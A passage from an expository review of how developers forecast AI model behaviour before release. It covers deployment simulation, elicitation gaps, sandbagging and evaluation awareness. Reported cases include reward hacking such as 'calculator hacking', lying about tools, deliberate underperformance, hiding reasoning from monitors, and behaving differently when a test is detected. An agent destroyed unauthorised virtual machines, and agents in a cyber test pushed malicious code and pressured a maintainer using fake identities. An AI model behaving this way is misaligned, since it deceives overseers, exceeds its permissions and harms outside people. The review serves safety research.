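1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and use the share of failing replies as the forecast.
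5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and then to check the train times. If the second message is sampled, GPT-5.4 receives both requests and GPT-5.2's plan, and writes the next reply. The grader judges only that reply. In early trials, simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Realistic openings also give the model few signs that it is being tested, and GPT-5.2 took replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

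### The GPT-5 forecasts

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about tools. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the results may not hold for those cases.

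The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay software and registered final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

Two simpler methods served as baselines. One used OpenAI's existing test, made up of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

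The comparison with difficult prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the six cases the prompts missed involved extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

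Forecasting the rates themselves proved harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
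| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But overall the method did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by

−[f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p)],

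where p is the forecast rate and f the observed one. A low score is good, and a forecast near zero for a failure that turns out to be common scores badly. Deployment simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 failures but the worse average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The large error on fabricated facts and the large success on lying about tools nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

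An earlier version of the analysis looked better, with p = 0.20. Williams and colleagues then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates seem a worse guide. They also corrected a mistake in the rates derived from the difficult prompts. After that correction, deployment simulation still did better than the prompts for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047), but they do not treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

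Simulation had a smaller error than the old rates for eight of the 11 failures whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer doesn't know in advance which failures those will be, and choosing them afterwards favours simulation because the old rate for each is, by definition, wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Before release, the developer can see only where the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight failures, and five of those moved in the predicted direction.

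The predictions of direction were more accurate partly because they compared the candidate's simulated rate with a simulated rate for the older model, so errors common to both cancelled out. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a predicted change of almost zero. The real rates were much higher, at 56.0 and 63.4, but also changed little.

Williams and colleagues also report that forecast and real failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. Much of that correlation exists because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the real rates of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

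### Calculator hacking and the search for new failures

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaved as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period.

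A later automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have used the method to find this behaviour before the real release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns only one, fairly common behaviour.

The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

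OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's pre-deployment tests, includes a test of whether a grader for coding agents can catch misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI removed the description of one known kind of misbehaviour at a time from the instructions. The grader still rated 95% of the severe cases at level 2 or above on a scale from 0 to 4. However, it gave fewer than half of them level 3, and OpenAI's staff mainly review cases at levels 3 and 4. The grader could therefore flag a new kind of severe misbehaviour without staff reviewing it.

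### Why the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed its own conversations with the same model. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate).

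The first factor measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of the replay environment. Suppose the forecast was 6 per 100,000, the replay of new conversations gave 8, and the real rate was 24. Changed conversations then made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.33, and the environment made it too low by a further factor of 3. The two errors can also offset each other, if one makes the forecast too low and the other makes it too high.

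Differences between the replay and the real product accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, not 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software that generated replies in the replay, which worked differently from ChatGPT's. They have since replaced it.

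More recent conversations might reduce the remaining error. The sample from GPT-5.2 ended on January 31, almost six weeks before the measurements of GPT-5.4 began. Failure rates often changed more from week to week under one model than they did when the next model arrived. OpenAI was revising the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation.

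### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts on other systems. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Restoring all of these to their original state is rarely practical, and an unreleased model with access to the live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

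Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

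With the original record, the simulator can return the same result for the same command and even reproduce a temporary outage. The record is less useful when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is also when new behaviour is most likely. The 49.5% figure also depends on the judge, which was based on GPT-5.4. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated continuations won about 42% of the time.

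Convincing tool responses do not guarantee accurate failure rates. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its misbehaviour rates were only just within the margin of error of the real rates.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside researchers cannot see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could serve as a substitute. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When used to predict which of two models would have the lower failure rate, the WildChat forecasts were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

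Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations predate that behaviour. Old conversations can therefore reveal some new failures. But across five models, prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure related to tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking, as for the other kinds. WildChat has few conversations involving tools or longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

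Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the reasoning matters more for some failures. In the test by Sheahan and Carroll, it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, perhaps because the reasoning shows doubts that the answer leaves out.

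Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any misbehaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Anthropic's Petri, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97, even though Petri's scenarios probe for dangerous behaviour and WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may measure a general tendency to behave safely, or that common faults such as invented facts dominate Petri's overall scores. If common faults dominate, a good score on either test is weak evidence about rare, serious failures. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out bias because that judge was also an OpenAI model.

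### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), forecasting that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, and poor responses on mental health about 40% less often. OpenAI now compares the two models' simulated rates, as it did in its earlier predictions of whether a rate would rise or fall. The replay environment had also improved. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar failures.

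OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. Better software should make the next forecast more accurate, but each change makes it harder to build a record of accuracy.

The forecast for coding agents was more accurate. It suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often, which OpenAI defines as those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, it found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

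OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The difference may still overstate the improvement, because the grader relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, and other OpenAI tests found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's. Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions.

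### One failure in ten million

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million replays, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and reweighting the results, but this requires knowing which conversations are risky.

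A low average failure rate can also hide a situation in which the model fails often. GPT-5.6 Sol received severe flags in only 0.135% of the replayed coding tasks. OpenAI also gave it exceptionally hard hacking problems, with another copy of the answer on an off-limits server. Without its usual safeguards and at its highest reasoning setting, the model attacked the server 55.4% of the time. Few ordinary coding sessions resemble that test, so replaying them would provide little evidence of how the model behaves in such situations.

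### Uses that old conversations do not contain

Replaying more conversations doesn't help with requests that nobody has made yet. People who have learned that a model can't manage a large software project have little reason to ask it to. A more capable model may get such requests within days of its release, perhaps along with new tools that fail in new ways. Changes in conversations caused only modest errors between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but people used those models for much the same things. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works when a model's abilities suddenly expand.

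A limited trial of the new model can supply some of the missing conversations. OpenAI drew part of the sample for its GPT-5.6 coding forecast from employees' sessions with a nearly finished version of the model. Those sessions could include tasks that nobody would have given GPT-5.5. But the trial also exposed employees to whatever the new model might do, and their work differs from the public's.

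## When tests understate what a model can or will do

A replay samples how a new model responds to ordinary requests. Developers also need to know the most it could do if somebody tried hard, because a decision to release it may rest on the claim that it cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack by itself. Tests often underestimate what a model can do, because users may find better ways to work with it than its testers did, and because it may perform below its ability during the test. Tests of how a model behaves can also mislead, since it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

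### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measures and the ability the model would show with better prompting, better tools, a larger computing budget or further training. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

A model that solves a hacking problem 2% of the time will probably fail a test that allows one attempt. But an attacker who can make 100 attempts, and can tell whether each one worked, has an 87% chance of success.

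Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on a common scale. They reviewed techniques that people apply to a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools, and software that picks the best of several answers. For each, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a web browser adds 8 points, the gain from the browser is

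10^(8/10) ≈ 6.3.

Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold one. Fine-tuning (a short period of further training), where it was used, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments, and the gains varied with the task. Many of the techniques are now standard, so the same factors may not apply to current models. The estimates are still useful for judging claims about what a model can't do. If a technique improves performance on a task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, a developer who leaves it out has in effect tested a model trained with a fifth of the computing power.

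### Scores that rise with the token budget

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how the number of tokens a model can use affects its performance in cyberattacks. Seven models attacked simulated networks, including a corporate one that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. Their scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token limit. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. This improvement required no extra skill from the person running the attack.

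On such a line, each tenfold increase in the token budget adds the same number of steps. If a model completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, extending the line gives 22 with a billion. But the model might get stuck at step 17, and only a test with a larger budget would show whether it does. To claim an upper limit, the developer would have to find a plateau or test with a bigger budget than any attacker is likely to have, which gets harder as tokens get cheaper.

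Scores can also be too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its research updates (*Notes*) on a check of code changes written by AI agents. All had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half. An automatic score may therefore exaggerate how useful an agent is in practice, even when better prompting could raise the score further. Another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

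### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR (2025) lists it among the ways an AI system could manipulate test results. More attempts or a larger budget won't reveal the hidden ability if the model holds back every time.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied whether further training would reveal abilities that a model hides. The researchers trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore these abilities fully, and it could also unlock abilities other than the one demonstrated. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, often worked too, but it has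 nothing to reward if the model never gives a good answer.

If a developer fine-tunes a candidate model on a dangerous task and it still fails, that is therefore better evidence of a limit than failure under prompting alone. But fine-tuning on a task requires correct demonstrations, which are difficult to supply when no person can do the task. The researchers had also used ordinary fine-tuning to hide the abilities, so it is not very surprising that more fine-tuning brought them back. An ability that a model had learned to hide over a long training run might be harder to recover.

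Detecting sandbagging is harder than removing it. In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Looking only at the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model convincingly. Further training consistently restored their full performance, even with a single correct demonstration, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

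The score after training is the better estimate of the upper limit on a model's ability, whatever the reason for the increase. But the reason matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the model's other test results.

Testers can also check the model's written reasoning for a plan to underperform. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 in which an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

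Another METR experiment gives some support for relying on written reasoning. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that it had used the clue. The same may hold for underperformance that takes planning, such as getting just enough answers wrong to stay below a threshold, but a model may not need to write any reasoning to give a single wrong answer.

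A model could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and tests can understate that ability too. In April 2026, METR reported how often four models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning. The average was 2.9%. After a small amount of fine-tuning on similar instructions, it rose to 8.8% on a different set of tasks.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

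Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts on it. A model may be able to identify a test if asked without ever bringing it up itself. It may also mention that it is probably being tested and then behave as it would have otherwise. Researchers need separate measurements of whether a model recognizes a test, whether it says so, and whether it changes its behavior, and the results can differ greatly.

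Williams and colleagues measured several forms of awareness in GPT-5.2, using real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and six groups of traditional tests. They measured its ability to recognise a test by giving each complete transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether the transcript came from real use or an evaluation. They also had a monitor search the model's original reasoning for unprompted statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, which checks how a model behaves rather than how capable it is. A separate monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model was being overseen. The table gives the results for four of the six groups of tests.

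| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

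In each of the six groups, GPT-5.2 correctly classified between 98.9% and 100% of the test transcripts. In its reasoning, it mostly cited the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py", and it rarely needed subtler clues. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

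Counting how often a model mentions a test isn't enough to show how often it can recognize one. GPT-5.2 could identify every transcript from the reward-hacking tests as a test, but it said that it was in an alignment test in only 1.2% of them.

Suppose a model could distinguish tests from real use as accurately as the fresh copy of GPT-5.2 did, and misbehaved only when it classified a conversation as real use. It would behave well in at least 98.9% of the traditional test runs but could misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. Replayed conversations would expose the misbehavior, because the model would also classify about 95% of them as real use. This advantage depends on the replay being convincing, and the figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that a replayed coding task can still look more like a test than the original did.

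Models may also recognise what kind of test they are in. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, summarised in METR's November 2026 updates, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart. The models often noticed that the environment looked fake, or that the task was a honeypot, a temptation planted to see whether the model would give in.

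Knowing what a tester is looking for is more useful to a model than knowing only that it is being tested. A model with that knowledge could behave impeccably in a test of its conduct and still choose whether to show or hide its full ability in a capability test. The study measures whether models can distinguish the two kinds of test, not whether they exploit the difference.

More realistic tests can make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulations of everyday use as a coding agent at a leading AI company. The models worked as research assistants and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI reports that they considered the possibility of a test much less often in this environment than in Anthropic's Petri, on which it was built. The researchers also ran the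 simulation with summaries of real tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude. Because these tasks were real, any remaining suspicion must have come from something in the simulated surroundings.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. Researchers can check this by changing the information the model has about its situation while keeping the task the same.

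At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, first compared six models' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, so these tests made them look less safe than they were. One would expect the opposite from models that behave better when they are being tested.

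Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For instance, a model might mistake a restriction for a puzzle it is supposed to solve, and bypass it in a test when it would have obeyed it in real use.

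A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a honeypot task: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The author did the work in a couple of days, chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier trials, and calls the findings very tentative.

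The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. The added line stated that Fable 5.2 was in a test, but it also hinted that the test was about the model's behaviour, and the test's objective was what mattered in the OpenAI experiment. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws. It may therefore have avoided cheating in the honeypots partly because it could recognise them.

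Recognising a test can also raise a model's ability score. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is weak evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure, though it does reveal a different skill.

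Developers have begun to look inside models for awareness of being tested, which may be present even if the model never mentions it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. During automated audits of the model's behaviour, an investigator with interpretability tools examined its internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, which meant that awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

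cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The omission could make a large difference. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts. If awareness affected only harmless choices, the model would also misbehave 1% of the time if it took those situations to be real. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in every one of the 43%, the rate would be 44%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published share of aware transcripts cannot narrow the range.

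### The July 2026 incident with Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, one of AISI's capability tests revealed misbehavior that the institute had not been looking for. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

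In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

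Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to. AISI had judged a prohibition unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions.

Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs (21%), but that rate is not an estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the conditions were unlike those of a released product and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

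AISI could not say at first whether the agent had believed that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out. The paper also includes a broader evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, each of which gives a model a cybersecurity challenge and a chance to attack outsiders through their software.

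In the replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the behaviour was most prominent in Mythos 5.

AISI (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. If the model had attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, this should have made attacks rarer. The result suggests that the talk of simulation was at least partly an excuse. It isn't conclusive, because the replays really were simulated and the model may not have believed what it was told. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even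 when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Both could have contributed, and a lower attack rate in a simulation that the models recognise can't show how much each did.

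Anthropic also studied four other incidents in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In a simulated replication, Anthropic found that newer Claude models did harm less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model that holds back only when it thinks the consequences are real can still do real harm if it mistakes a real environment for a simulation.

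## Why abilities sometimes appear suddenly

Most of the methods described so far need a finished model to test. Before then, developers can try to extrapolate from smaller models, but if all of those lack an ability, there is no trend to extend. Some other measurement might still help predict the ability, depending on why it appears when it does.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, which they called emergent. One example is arithmetic. GPT-3's scores began to jump at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations of training (the elementary calculations that chips perform), while LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed about 10²³ for the same problems.

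An ability can appear at different sizes in different models. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the architecture might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of architecture. A PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 other tests where GPT-3 had not, perhaps because its training data was better. Flat scores therefore don't show that an ability is out of reach, or how much larger a model must be to acquire it.

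These models are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about what caused the jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is also disputed whether the jumps were sudden. Several of the proposed explanations could be true at once.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task takes L steps, each with an independent probability p of success, the model completes the whole task with probability

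p^L.

For a task of 20 steps, steady progress on each step produces a steep rise in completed tasks:

| Success rate per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

Schaeffer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth.

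Small tests make the jumps look sharper. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 30% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 0.24% of the time, and it has a 78% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two scores, one for matching the right answer exactly and one for choosing the right option. The team also created a jump on purpose. A small network that compressed and reconstructed images improved smoothly as it was made larger, but it seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

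One reply is that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack that stops at step 19 of 20 may do no damage. A finer score can also measure the wrong thing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on a word-unscrambling test, the number of token corrections was only weakly related to whether the word was right and stopped improving as models grew. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden on one score and gradual on another. That matters less to a forecaster than whether the gradual score can be used to predict when the sudden one will rise.

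If compounding is the cause, developers could have predicted the jump by measuring success on each step. Small errors in that measurement would change the forecast considerably. On a 20-step task, a model that succeeds at 98% of steps would complete 67% of tasks, compared with 82% if it succeeds at 99% of steps. The forecast also assumes that the steps are independent. If a model fails every step of one task in five and no steps of the others, its success rate per step is 80%, but it completes 80% of the tasks, not the 1% expected if the steps were independent.

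Another way to get a trend from weak models is to do some of the work for them. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps will finish a 20-step task 33% of the time if someone supplies the first 15 steps. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without it.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that every jump is an illusion. Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation and found it incomplete. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved while the ordinary scores stayed flat, but they couldn't tell from the improvement when those scores would rise. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label, so errors can't compound over a long answer.

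### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice test, a model's score depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. It gets the question right if it divides the other 60% equally among three wrong answers, but not if it gives 50% to one of them.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how the scoring method affects predictability, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the computing power used in training and the probability the model gave to the right answer. On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they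 rescaled the probabilities so that those of the listed options added up to 1, only 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the relationship further.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. Larger models tend to give more probability to the right answer and to plausible wrong ones, and the score changes only when the right answer becomes, or stops being, the most probable option on a question. To forecast the score, a developer would need to predict the probability of every option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

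A smoother score can remove a sudden jump, but the resulting curve can still be hard to predict. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made jumps in LaMDA's results disappear by using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The 2024 study found that the Brier score did not restore the lost relationship with computing power.

### Loss thresholds

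Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that some jumps are real but depend on pretraining loss, not model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size.

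On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores rose gradually. The threshold was nearly the same for all four tests, although they differed in language and format.

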